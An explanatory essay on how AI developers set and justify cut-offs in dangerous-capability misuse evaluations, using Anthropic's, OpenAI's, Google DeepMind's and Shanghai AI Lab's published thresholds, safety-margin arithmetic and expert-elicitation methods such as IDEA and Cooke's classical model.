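# How to show that a misuse-evaluation threshold is not too conservative

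## What is a misuse-evaluation cut-off, and when is it too conservative?

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone deliberately cause serious harm, such as by building a biological or chemical weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, and many have published a policy that says how they will act on the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes such policies as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer adds stated safeguards if a model's capabilities pass a stated level. Twelve developers had published one by April 2026, and nearly all of the policies cover both weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

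The developer has to judge where to set that level. If it is too high, a dangerous model is released with weak safeguards. If it is too low, the developer restricts a harmless model, and people lose its help with ordinary biology or security work. A developer can always defend a low level as conservative, meaning that it triggers safeguards early, but this doesn't show that the level is sensible, because an even lower one would be more conservative still. On a test where a high score signals danger, a level of 40 is more conservative than 50, and 10 is more conservative than either.

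### Threshold, cut-off and response

Much of the literature uses "threshold" for two different things. One is a capability threshold, which here means a description in words of an ability that a developer says requires stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets it at the level where access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. In biology the wording has largely converged. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, found in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* that, as of May 2025, the definitions were slight variations on the idea that a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Whether a model meets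 that description depends largely on what "significantly" means, and the Forum concedes that developers must still use their own judgement about this.

Developers can't directly test whether a model has reached a capability threshold such as helping an amateur build a weapon, because it would be unethical and too expensive to watch an amateur try. They use proxy tasks instead, such as multiple-choice questions. The cut-off is the score or result on a particular test that the developer takes as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. The connection between the cut-off and the threshold can be loose. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, OpenAI once treated an expert's mark of 8 out of 10 on written answers as a sign of increased concern, a number that its researchers admitted was fairly arbitrary.

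The response is what the developer then does, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring users, limiting access to people it has vetted, tightening security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), or withholding the model altogether. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, agree to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capability and to describe separately the safeguards that each tier would require.

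So a critic who says that a developer is too conservative could mean any of three things.

The complaint may be that a model passes the cut-off before it has the ability that the capability threshold describes. Planned Obsolescence gives an example. The UK's AI Safety Institute had experts write biology questions that a web search would not easily answer, and by 2024 leading models did as well as PhD students who spent an hour on each question and could look up anything online. Those models would have passed a cut-off set at matching PhD students. But the questions tested knowledge, and models of that period performed far below PhD level when FutureHouse, a research start-up, asked them to troubleshoot laboratory protocols.

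A threshold may also be criticized as too conservative because the model has the ability being tested but that ability is not dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum allows that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and hard-to-acquire materials. Some developers measure a model's help against what people could find online in a fixed year, which stops the standard from slipping as everyone's tools improve. But this also means a model might cross the threshold while adding little to what its users could get elsewhere today.

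Safeguards can also be too broad even when the evaluation was right to trigger them. A model that refused every request would be harmless but useless. The recitals of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, call for methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and state that this precision takes more technical effort than blunter methods.

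These disagreements call for different evidence and different remedies. To settle a disagreement about the cut-off, one would compare test scores with what people can actually do with the model. A disagreement about the capability threshold depends on how harm comes about and which steps a model can make easier. A disagreement about the response depends on what the safeguards block. Raising a cut-off does little for a biologist whose legitimate questions keep getting blocked by a filter, because the same filter returns once a later model passes the new cut-off.

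How early a cut-off can reasonably be also depends on what happens when a model passes it. An early cut-off does little harm if the only result is more testing. The same cut-off needs a much stronger justification if the result is a pause in development or a decision never to publish the weights.

### Kinds of test

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. SecureBio's VCT, for example, has 322 questions about practical laboratory know-how, written by PhD-level virologists. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and cover many topics, but Zhang notes that they are poor at modelling the back-and-forth of a real misuse attempt. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and probe the model for dangerous help. Unlike a benchmark, they can follow up on a half-useful answer, but the result depends on who the experts are and what resources they have.

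An uplift trial is a controlled study that measures uplift, the difference in performance between people who have access to a model and people who have a stated alternative, usually internet search alone. Of the available methods, it most closely matches the wording of most capability thresholds, but it is slow and expensive if the task is at all realistic. The result also depends on the participants, the time allowed and the tasks. In cyber, developers can also give a model software tools and have it attempt the steps of an attack in a test environment. Such a test is much harder to run safely from end to end in biology.

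The Frontier Model Forum thinks that no single result is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and that developers should decide based on the accumulated evidence. That seems right, but it makes any one cut-off harder to defend, because the developer has to explain what that cut-off contributes to that decision.

### False alarms and misses

Take an invented benchmark with scores from 0 to 100, on which the developer puts the cut-off at 50.

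| | Model scores 50 or more | Model scores below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the dangerous capability | Correct alarm: safeguards come on when people need them | Miss: a dangerous model goes out without the added safeguards |
| Model lacks the dangerous capability | False alarm: safeguards restrict a harmless model | Correct all-clear: the model goes out without needless restrictions |

Lowering the cut-off to 40 flags some dangerous models that the higher cut-off missed, but it also causes false alarms for some harmless models that the higher cut-off cleared. A cut-off can avoid both errors only if every dangerous model outscores every harmless one on the test.

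It is hard to settle whether a cut-off is too conservative because the developer sees only which side of it a model falls on. The developer has to infer whether the model is actually dangerous, since nobody may run the experiment that would show it. Even if someone could prove that one alarm was false, that would not show that the cut-off was too low, because any cut-off that catches nearly all dangerous models on an imperfect test will also catch some harmless ones.

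### What a high or low score can settle

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological test results, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to say which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. They give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices with a science degree score 60%. Answering multiple-choice questions is likely much easier than helping at a real bench, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level ability. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of that ability and calls for more testing. This is a rule-out test, because a low score is good evidence that the capability is absent but a high score is only weak evidence that it is present. On a rule-in test, a high score is good evidence that the capability is present.

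Some invented rates for the benchmark above show how lopsided this can be. Suppose 95 in 100 models with the dangerous capability would score 50 or more, and so would 40 in 100 models without it. Suppose also that, before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance its new model has the capability. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a score below 50 cuts that chance to about 1%, while a score of 50 or more raises it only to about 21%.

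Suppose we move the cut-off to 80, and 60 in 100 dangerous models and 5 in 100 harmless ones reach it. Reaching the cut-off now raises the chance that a model is dangerous to about 57%, which is a serious warning. But falling short leaves that chance at about 4.5%, so the test gives less reassurance than before.

A cut-off with many false alarms may therefore be working as a rule-out test should. When a model passes the cut-off, the developer has only failed to rule danger out, so it would be a mistake to report the pass as a finding of danger. Whether a 21% chance justifies the full set of safeguards or just a harder test depends on the downsides of each.

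There is some disagreement about whether tests can show that a model is safe. Planned Obsolescence says that a model which fails current dangerous-capability tests is probably safe, while one which passes may or may not be dangerous. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons nearly the opposite in February 2026. Zhang quotes him as saying that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" and "cannot show that it is safe". These positions are probably closer than they sound. Planned Obsolescence is discussing tests far easier than the real task, so failing them is good evidence that a model can't do the task. Krueger's warning matters most when testers may not have elicited the model's best performance, or when the harm could come by a route nobody tested. A low score rules out a capability only if the harm requires the tested skill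 and the testers got close to the model's full ability.

Rule-out tests also stop being useful once every new model passes them, because they can no longer show that a model lacks the capability being tested. Anthropic said in the same month, about its model Claude Opus 4.6, that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". A developer in that position adds safeguards because it can't rule the capability out, and the size of its safety margin starts to matter a great deal.

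### What a safety margin is for

The safety margin is the distance a developer deliberately leaves between the cut-off and the level at which it thinks danger begins. If the developer thinks danger begins at 75 on the invented benchmark and sets the cut-off at 50, the margin is 25 points. What could justify a margin of 25 points rather than 5 or 40?

A cut-off is set below the danger level partly to allow for measurement error. If the benchmark has 100 independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model whose true score is 75, the standard error is about 4.3 points. With an allowance of two standard errors, about 9 points, a model at the danger level would rarely score below the cut-off through bad luck with the questions.

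The test may also fail to bring out some of the model's capability. Capability elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get the best from a model, and attackers may find tricks that the testers did not. The Google DeepMind paper cites work that raised performance on a cyber benchmark by up to 20 times, with techniques such as tools and step-by-step reasoning. The FutureHouse comparison had a related weakness, since the human experts could use tools and the models could not. Suppose the developer allows 9 points for this. The allowance should depend on how hard the testers tried, so a developer that has already given the model good tools and extra training cannot claim the full allowance as well. Testers could always improve elicitation further, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that putting in more effort than an attacker plausibly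 would is likely too conservative.

The remaining reason is progress before the next test. Developers cannot test constantly, so they set the cut-off below the danger level by a margin measured in months of progress or in "effective compute" (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods). The UK institute found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, or a little over 2 points a month. Those models are long out of date, and the pace may be quite different now. If scores on the invented benchmark rose at that rate and the developer tested every three months, it would need a margin of about 7 points.

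The cut-off is then 75 − 9 − 9 − 7 = 50. These numbers are made up, but writing the margin this way lets a critic dispute each one separately. With 400 questions instead of 100, the allowance for measurement error would halve and the cut-off could rise to about 55. Adding the allowances together is already cautious, because it assumes that all the worst cases occur together. A developer that subtracts another 10 points "to be safe" needs to explain what those points are for, because otherwise it has probably counted the same doubt twice.

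The safety margin in the Code of Practice must similarly account for capability gains after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment such as poor elicitation, and safeguards that fail or that someone gets around. Safeguard failure seems more relevant to the response when a model reaches the cut-off than to the cut-off itself, since a model below the cut-off has no added safeguards to fail.

### When is a margin arbitrary?

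A margin can reasonably be called justified if the developer stated it in advance, each part of it accounts for a named source of error, and some possible finding would change it, and arbitrary if it lacks these features.

Stating the margin in advance matters because a developer that has already seen the score can pick whichever number gives the answer it wants, in either direction. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that testers agree on the level while designing the test rather than debate it during the evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report whether they chose their score ranges before or after running the test. Choosing a number in advance is not enough on its own, because the number may still be arbitrary.

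Developers therefore need to name the sources of error that a safety buffer covers, but they do not always do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying that it may adjust its "alert threshold" if the pace of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. The reviewers had to guess what the buffer was meant to cover, and asked for more detail on how the developer had ensured it was wide enough.

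That statement also omits any finding that would narrow the margin, though it describes one that would widen it. The Code of Practice requires developers to report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's acceptability would no longer hold, which again guards mainly against too little caution. If no result could lead the developer to raise the cut-off, the margin can only grow. Guarding against too much caution therefore means describing such a result, for example an uplift trial in which people gained nothing from a model that had crossed the cut-off.

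Whether a margin is arbitrary depends on whether anyone could find out if it is too large. An arbitrary margin can still be sensible, because a developer might guess well, and even a carefully reasoned margin might turn out to be far too cautious.

A margin built only from named errors may be too small, because the worst errors may be ones nobody has thought of. Any allowance for unknown errors still needs an explanation. Under the Code, a margin should reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer that has judged several earlier models can check how far off those judgements were and use that record to set the allowance.

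## How have AI developers set their cut-offs?

Most developers publish a capability threshold without saying which test result would count as reaching it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers for the research organization Epoch AI. None of the biological evaluations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta came with a clear cut-off of its own, and four other developers had published no evidence of running any. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for its model Claude Opus 4 and stated a cut-off for most of them. It is therefore the best case for examining how developers choose cut-offs, although this means that the most open developer attracts the most criticism.

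### The cut-offs for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The capability threshold at the time was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model with this ability needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which add protection against misuse and theft of the weights. Anthropic later limited this threshold to chemical and biological weapons and now calls it CB-1. A higher level, ASL-4, was for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

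The table lists the main biological tests. Creative biology and computational biology concern ASL-4, and the rest concern ASL-3.

| Test | Cut-off | Reason given for the number | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on written plans | 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant added risk | Anthropic's threat analysis | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | None | 83% and 72% |
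| VCT virology questions | 22.1% | Average score of expert virologists | Above the cut-off |
| 33 knowledge questions | As good as experts on more than 80% of questions | Expert answers; none for the 80% | 17 of 33 |
| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Human level on all four | Human scores | Human level on three |
| Creative biology | No clear cut-off; weak reassurance if no better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 | An earlier model's score | 45%, against 41% |
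| Six computational biology tasks | A lower and an upper bound for each | Advice from outside partners | Clearly below the lower bound on four |
| Expert red-teaming | None | Specialists' judgement | More risk in some parts of the process |

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but had not concluded that it was.

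### Expert averages

The cut-off for VCT, the virology test introduced earlier, is 22.1%, the average score that SecureBio reported for human experts. As Ho and Berg point out, those experts had the internet and answered questions in their own specialities, so the cut-off is demanding even though it looks low. The reasoning is that a model that matches specialists could give a novice some of their knowledge. It also helps that Anthropic didn't choose the number and that anyone can look it up.

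The expert average of 22.1% marks the start of danger only if a lack of expert-level answers is what stops would-be attackers. Anthropic does not seem to have relied on that assumption. It released Sonnet 4 without the stronger safeguards, even though that model also scored above 22.1%.

Staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote the 33 knowledge questions, and groups of novices, intermediates and experts answered them in 2024. A model reaches the cut-off if it does at least as well as the experts on more than 80% of the questions, which means at least 27 of the 33. The 80% figure is unexplained, although it decides the result. The four Claude models with published results beat the experts on 17 or 18 questions, so all of them would have passed a cut-off of one half, but none came near the actual one. Anthropic also warned that human marking made these scores unreliable, which would usually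 be a reason for a wider safety margin.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also uses expert baselines, which put its "yellow line" for troubleshooting laboratory protocols at 41.3%. Yellow lines give early warning, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. "Red lines" mark intolerable risk, and the developer of a model that crosses one should suspend development or deployment. The lab tested 18 models from Chinese and Western developers against these lines.

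Shanghai AI Lab's tests of this skill include ProtocolQA, which is also one of the four LAB-Bench tasks that Anthropic uses. Its developers put artificial errors into published protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make at a bench, and they note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. If they are right, basing the cut-off on real experts' scores does little good, because the test doesn't measure the relevant skill. Shanghai AI Lab concluded from its biological and chemical results only that it could not rule out that most of the models were past the yellow line, and it wanted detailed threat modelling before claiming more.

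### Uplift ratios

An uplift ratio is the average score of people who had a model divided by the average score of people who did not. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan, and Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic wrote that, according to its threat analysis, uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk and uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable, but it did not explain the analysis.

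Ho and Berg noticed that the 5× criterion makes little sense if scores stop at 100%. The control group averaged 25%, so a fivefold gain would take the assisted group to 125%. With a 100% cap, the largest possible ratio is 1 divided by the control group's score, here 1/0.25 = 4. A model that helped every participant write a perfect plan would still fall short of the level at which Anthropic thought the added risk became significant. A 5× ratio would be possible only if the control group scored 20% or less. Ho and Berg allow that the rubric may permit scores above 100%, since Anthropic did not give the range.

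Anthropic also offered a second criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, but this doesn't help. Ho and Berg's best guess is that raw uplift means the gain divided by the assisted group's score. That equals 1 − 1/U, where U is the uplift ratio, which is exactly 0.8 when U = 5, so the second criterion would be the first in another form. They would find it more natural to subtract one score from the other, but adding 80 points to the unassisted group's 25% gives 105%, which is also impossible.

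Anthropic probably worked out the ratio for something other than this trial. It acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy for a real attack, but said it had still adopted "a similar uplift threshold to be conservative". A novice's chance of succeeding in the real world is presumably tiny and could easily grow fivefold, say from 1% to 5%. A written plan's score can't grow fivefold if it starts at 25%, because it would exceed 100%.

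Caution justifies the 2.8× cut-off, because people probably gain more on written tasks than they would in a laboratory, and a cut-off that ignores this difference will trigger early. The same argument can't justify the 5× cut-off, which could never trigger because the scale stops at 100%.

The 5× criterion made no difference in the end. Opus 4 scored 2.53×, which was acceptable under Anthropic's rule, but Anthropic thought this was too close to 2.8× to rule out danger. It cleared Sonnet 4 at 1.70×. The cut-off it used in practice was therefore somewhere between 1.70× and 2.53×, and Anthropic has not said where. Its caution about Opus 4 was sensible, because the trial was small and Anthropic gave a range of 13 points either side of the average for both Opus 4 and the control group. At the extremes of those ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the trial was much less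 precise than a cut-off stated to one decimal place.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives 2.8× as the only ASL-3 cut-off and no longer includes the 5× figure. Anthropic's later trials with experts use a criterion of 2×. The two criteria are hard to compare, even though 2× looks more conservative, because experts score higher without help and have less room to improve. A group that scores 50% alone can at most double its score. Increases from 10% to 20% and from 40% to 80% are also both 2×, but only the second group ends up able to do most of the task. A developer that publishes a ratio should therefore publish the control group's score with it.

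### Precaution when danger cannot be ruled out

In explaining its decision on Opus 4, Anthropic did not rely on any one of these numbers. It called the new safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action", which it took because it could not clearly rule out the risks that ASL-3 is meant to address. Ho and Berg think this was largely justified, despite their complaints about the tests. In effect, they treat the public biology benchmarks as rule-out tests, and the leading models had by then scored well on nearly all of them. They also say the tests are not strong evidence that models can help amateurs develop bioweapons. This is consistent with supporting Anthropic's decision if the developer has the burden of showing that a model is safe.

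OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" level for biology, although it stated that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces that definition, under which a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with someone who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 the same way in April 2026.

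OpenAI's baseline year, 2021, was before ChatGPT, so almost any capable model will look helpful by that standard, and OpenAI will find it hard to rule out High. Anthropic compared Opus 4 with the tools of 2023, so the two companies could reach different verdicts about the same model even if they agreed on the facts. Neither company's wording gives a reason for its choice of year.

Google DeepMind has one threshold in this area, "CBRN uplift level 1", for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Applying this threshold requires more than applying OpenAI's, because someone has to estimate the harm as well as the uplift. Anterola and colleagues draw the same contrast in cyber, saying a model could meet OpenAI's High level without triggering Google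 DeepMind's. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN level. Unless it publishes the cut-offs behind that judgement, outsiders can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than GPT-5 or Google DeepMind was just less cautious.

Precaution is a good reason to act under doubt, but it can't determine where to set the cut-off, because some doubt remains at every score. By clearing Sonnet 4, Anthropic at least showed that a fairly strong model could still fall on the safe side of its cut-off.

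Anthropic has not set a threshold for cyber capabilities. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the document that ties its safeguards to its test results, mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible source of serious risk but left the threshold undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests its models for cyber capabilities, but that the policy no longer commits it to adding safeguards based on the results.

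### Numbers with no stated reason

Anthropic's cut-offs for the two long virology tasks are the clearest examples. A score below 50% clears the model, a score above 80% counts as a positive sign of the capability, and a score in between leads to more testing. The middle range is a good idea because a single score may be inconclusive. But Anthropic gave no reason for either number, and it's unclear what the upper one committed it to. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, counting the best of five attempts, and 72% on the other. Anthropic said this increased its concern, but it did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. Perhaps a model has to score above 80% on both tasks, but Anthropic did not say how it combines the results.

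Shanghai AI Laboratory's cyber cut-offs have a different weakness, which is that the researchers proposed them only after seeing their results, and every model they had tested came out on the safe side. The cut-offs apply to a "safety score" on which a low number signals danger, so a higher cut-off is more conservative. The researchers suggested warning levels of 0.6 on the CyBench benchmark, for a model that helps human attackers, and 0.5 on the PACEbench benchmark, for a model that attacks on its own. They added that they could not yet rule out that frontier models had crossed the yellow lines, and as a precaution they recommended stronger safeguards for any model near them.

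Developers may have good reasons for their cut-offs that they prefer to keep private. Anthropic says that some of its biological cut-offs and results are too sensitive to publish, and that it shares the complete assessment with outside partners. Ho and Berg accept that this justifies some of the secrecy, but they don't think it can explain all of it, because Anthropic also left out harmless details, such as whether a score in its uplift trial can exceed 100%.

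### From cut-offs to a "compelling argument"

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anterola and colleagues found that, unlike earlier versions, it does not specify in advance which evaluations would indicate that a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.2, from April, instead calls for the developer to give "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic now decides whether a model has crossed a threshold after seeing the results, when it writes the system card.

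The new standard also shifts the focus from what the model can do, which a cut-off measures, to what people are likely to do with it once safeguards are in place. In its February report, written under version 3.0, which requires a "strong argument", Anthropic acknowledged that its most capable models might well meet the threshold for known weapons, though it was highly uncertain about this. It still claimed to satisfy the policy because it had filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the weights. It therefore no longer made much practical difference whether Opus 4.6 had crossed CB-1.

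This changed which models get the expensive tests. Anthropic requires ASL-3 safeguards for any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, and did not repeat the uplift trial for Opus 4.6. It reserves such trials for weaker models that might not need the safeguards. That is a reasonable way to save money, but if the 2025 alarm was false, Anthropic is now unlikely to find out, because it no longer runs the trial on the models the alarm affects.

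In defence of version 3 of the policy, the old cut-offs had little effect on Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 even though its uplift result should have cleared it of needing them, and did not declare the threshold crossed after a virology score above 80%. Version 3 arguably describes more honestly how Anthropic was already making these decisions. An argument can also include evidence that no single score captures, such as how often people get past the filters.

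A developer is easier to hold to a cut-off than to an argument, because it can find its own argument compelling whatever the results are. Outsiders could have pointed to 2.8× and asked why Anthropic had departed from it. They could hold a developer to an argument in the same way only if the developer named beforehand the findings that would defeat it.

This matters most for novel weapons, the subject of CB-2. In February Anthropic had not yet extended its filters to cover all model uses that might contribute to such weapons. Its argument that the risk was low depended entirely on its models' limited capabilities, which meant it depended on the tests and the wording of the threshold.

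### Do the tests get harder once models pass them?

A developer could avoid ever reaching a threshold by replacing each test with a harder one as soon as its models pass. Parts of Anthropic's record look like this. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed the VCT cut-off before Opus 4, so Anthropic declared the test saturated, and by February 2026 it was reporting the scores only to show the trend. Ho and Berg think the word "saturated" was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, so although models had passed the cut-off, the test still had plenty of room to distinguish better models from worse ones.

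On the creative biology test, SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%, and Sonnet 3.7 had apparently exceeded that too. Anthropic therefore compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 and found their similar scores weakly reassuring. But it warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which a series of small steps hides the fact that an important line has been crossed, and it declined to treat the test as strong evidence. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 60%, compared with 14% for people with PhDs.

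Results on the computational biology tasks followed the same pattern. Opus 4 was clearly below the lower bound on four of the six tasks. Opus 4.6 was above the lower bound on all six and above the upper bound on three, and it also beat the human baseline on a set of difficult problems in analysing biological data. Anthropic still judged that its models fell short of CB-2. It had evidence from a harder trial, in which people with PhDs used the model to work out a difficult laboratory procedure. Their answers contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic counts 1.8 or more as enough to rule out the danger. It also had the opinions of specialists, who generally found the model useful for working faster and more broadly but not consistently capable of original ideas.

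The charge of moving the goalposts seems wrong for CB-1. When the easy tests stopped giving reassurance, Anthropic added safeguards without waiting for a harder test to prove them necessary. A careful developer should also replace a test that can no longer rule out the risk, and Ho and Berg suggest that harder evaluations may be the only way to reduce the uncertainty much further. The charge is stronger for CB-2, since models passed several tests and no new safeguards followed. Anthropic's best answer is that 5.6 is far from 1.8. That answer holds as long as the trial stays in use, but it would look very poor if a later model got below 1.8 and Anthropic then replaced the trial.

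A developer can avoid this suspicion when it changes a test by running older models through the new version. Deloitte did something similar when it revised its rubric for the uplift trial. It regraded the earlier Sonnet 3.7 results with the new rubric and got 1.53×, so readers could see that the higher figure for Opus 4 came from the model and not from the change in rubric.

### The rewording of CB-2

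In early 2026, CB-2 covered models able to "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to produce weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic quoted this wording in February and stated that its models lacked this ability.

Two months later, Anthropic gave a rather different account in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote. It wrote that if CB-2's wording is taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" provide significant help of this kind. It called this "a very literal reading of the current language" that did not match the risks the policy was about, and judged that Opus 4.7 did not cross CB-2. It added that it would probably revise the wording. It also found CB-1 so loosely specified that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed it.

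The revision came in version 3.3. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a third-party record of changes to companies' terms, a model now meets CB-2 only if it could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. It based its choice of safeguards partly on its judgment that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had argued similarly for Claude Opus 4.8, which it found to be no advance on Claude Mythos Preview. Such comparisons greatly reduce the testing needed, but any mistake in assessing the first model carries over to the next.

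One can read the new wording as correcting a threshold that was too broad. A program that quickly finds the right papers is a significant help to any team of experts. If that is enough to cross CB-2, nearly every good model crosses it, and the threshold no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest. The safeguards would also apply to ordinary biology, and Anthropic had warned in a February report that blocking every relevant use could seriously harm beneficial research. There is also some evidence that the narrower meaning came first. In the same report, Anthropic compared the role of AI in this threat to that of "a team of world-class human experts", which is close to what version 3.3 apparently requires.

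The other reading is that Anthropic loosened the standard once its models had met it. The order of events fits, since the models met the original wording, read literally, but did not meet the new wording that Anthropic then wrote. Anthropic also interprets and rewrites the threshold that binds it. And the earlier documents don't all favour the narrow meaning. When Anthropic described the ASL-4 danger in May 2025, it included models that help a weapons programme by "substantially accelerating existing processes". A model could do that without replacing any specialist, and speed is one of the things the specialists praised about Opus 4.6.

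Each reading seems partly right. The February comparison makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the narrower meaning in April to get out of a difficulty, and a threshold that "many models already" meet did need fixing. But if ConductAtlas has the new wording right, the change is more than a clarification, because acceleration counted in 2025 and now counts only when the model could replace the experts outright. Anthropic could answer much of the suspicion by judging the same models under both wordings and publishing both verdicts, along with the test result that would show a model had met the new wording.

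## How should experts be asked for probabilities, and how reliable are their answers?

A developer that says danger begins at a certain score needs some view of how that score relates to real harm. Experiments can't measure this relationship directly, so developers ask specialists, as Anthropic did for its computational biology tasks. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or other quantities from specialists. Unlike informal advice, it records what each expert estimated and why, for critics to examine.

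Most such procedures descend from the Delphi method, which the RAND research institute developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts then revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 American assessment of five nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years. AI developers release models far more often than that, so they need a quicker method.

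### The IDEA protocol

IDEA is a modified version of Delphi that experts can complete remotely. The letters stand for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate".

The organizers first have to define the event whose probability they want, because a question such as "How dangerous is this model to computer security?" has no numerical answer. They could ask experts for the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model would complete a specified step of an attack on a large company within six months. They also need the chance without the model to calculate the uplift.

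Each expert then studies the same material and, working alone, writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. If the discussion came first, the most confident or senior person might set the answer for everyone. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the first two. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence. An expert might answer 2%, 20%, 8% and "80% sure". Since experts choose their own level of confidence, the organizers should convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. Converting this range to 90% confidence by simple proportional stretching would make it about 1% to 22%.

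The experts next see one another's estimates and discuss them. The discussion shows whether everyone has understood the question in the same way, and it lets people share evidence and challenge weak reasoning. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, stress that its aim is not consensus. Each expert then makes a second estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically. Any remaining disagreement stays visible in the individual answers.

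### Weighting experts by their record

A simple average gives every expert the same influence, even if some are much better at estimating probabilities than others. Organizers can test how good each expert is with calibration questions, which come from the same field as the real question and have answers that the organizers know but the experts do not. The best-known method for turning the results into weights is the "classical model" of Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis.

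For each calibration question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions the truth should fall below the low value about 5% of the time, between the low value and the median 45%, between the median and the high value 45%, and above the high value 5%. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would depart from this pattern at least as much by chance. It is calculated from 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals and p is the share that should have. For a well-calibrated expert, this quantity roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the probability.

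Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The truth falls below the first expert's range once, in the lower part four times, in the upper part four times and above the range once. Her score is about 0.83. The truth falls below the second expert's range three times, in the lower part twice, in the upper part three times and above the range twice. His score is about 0.014.

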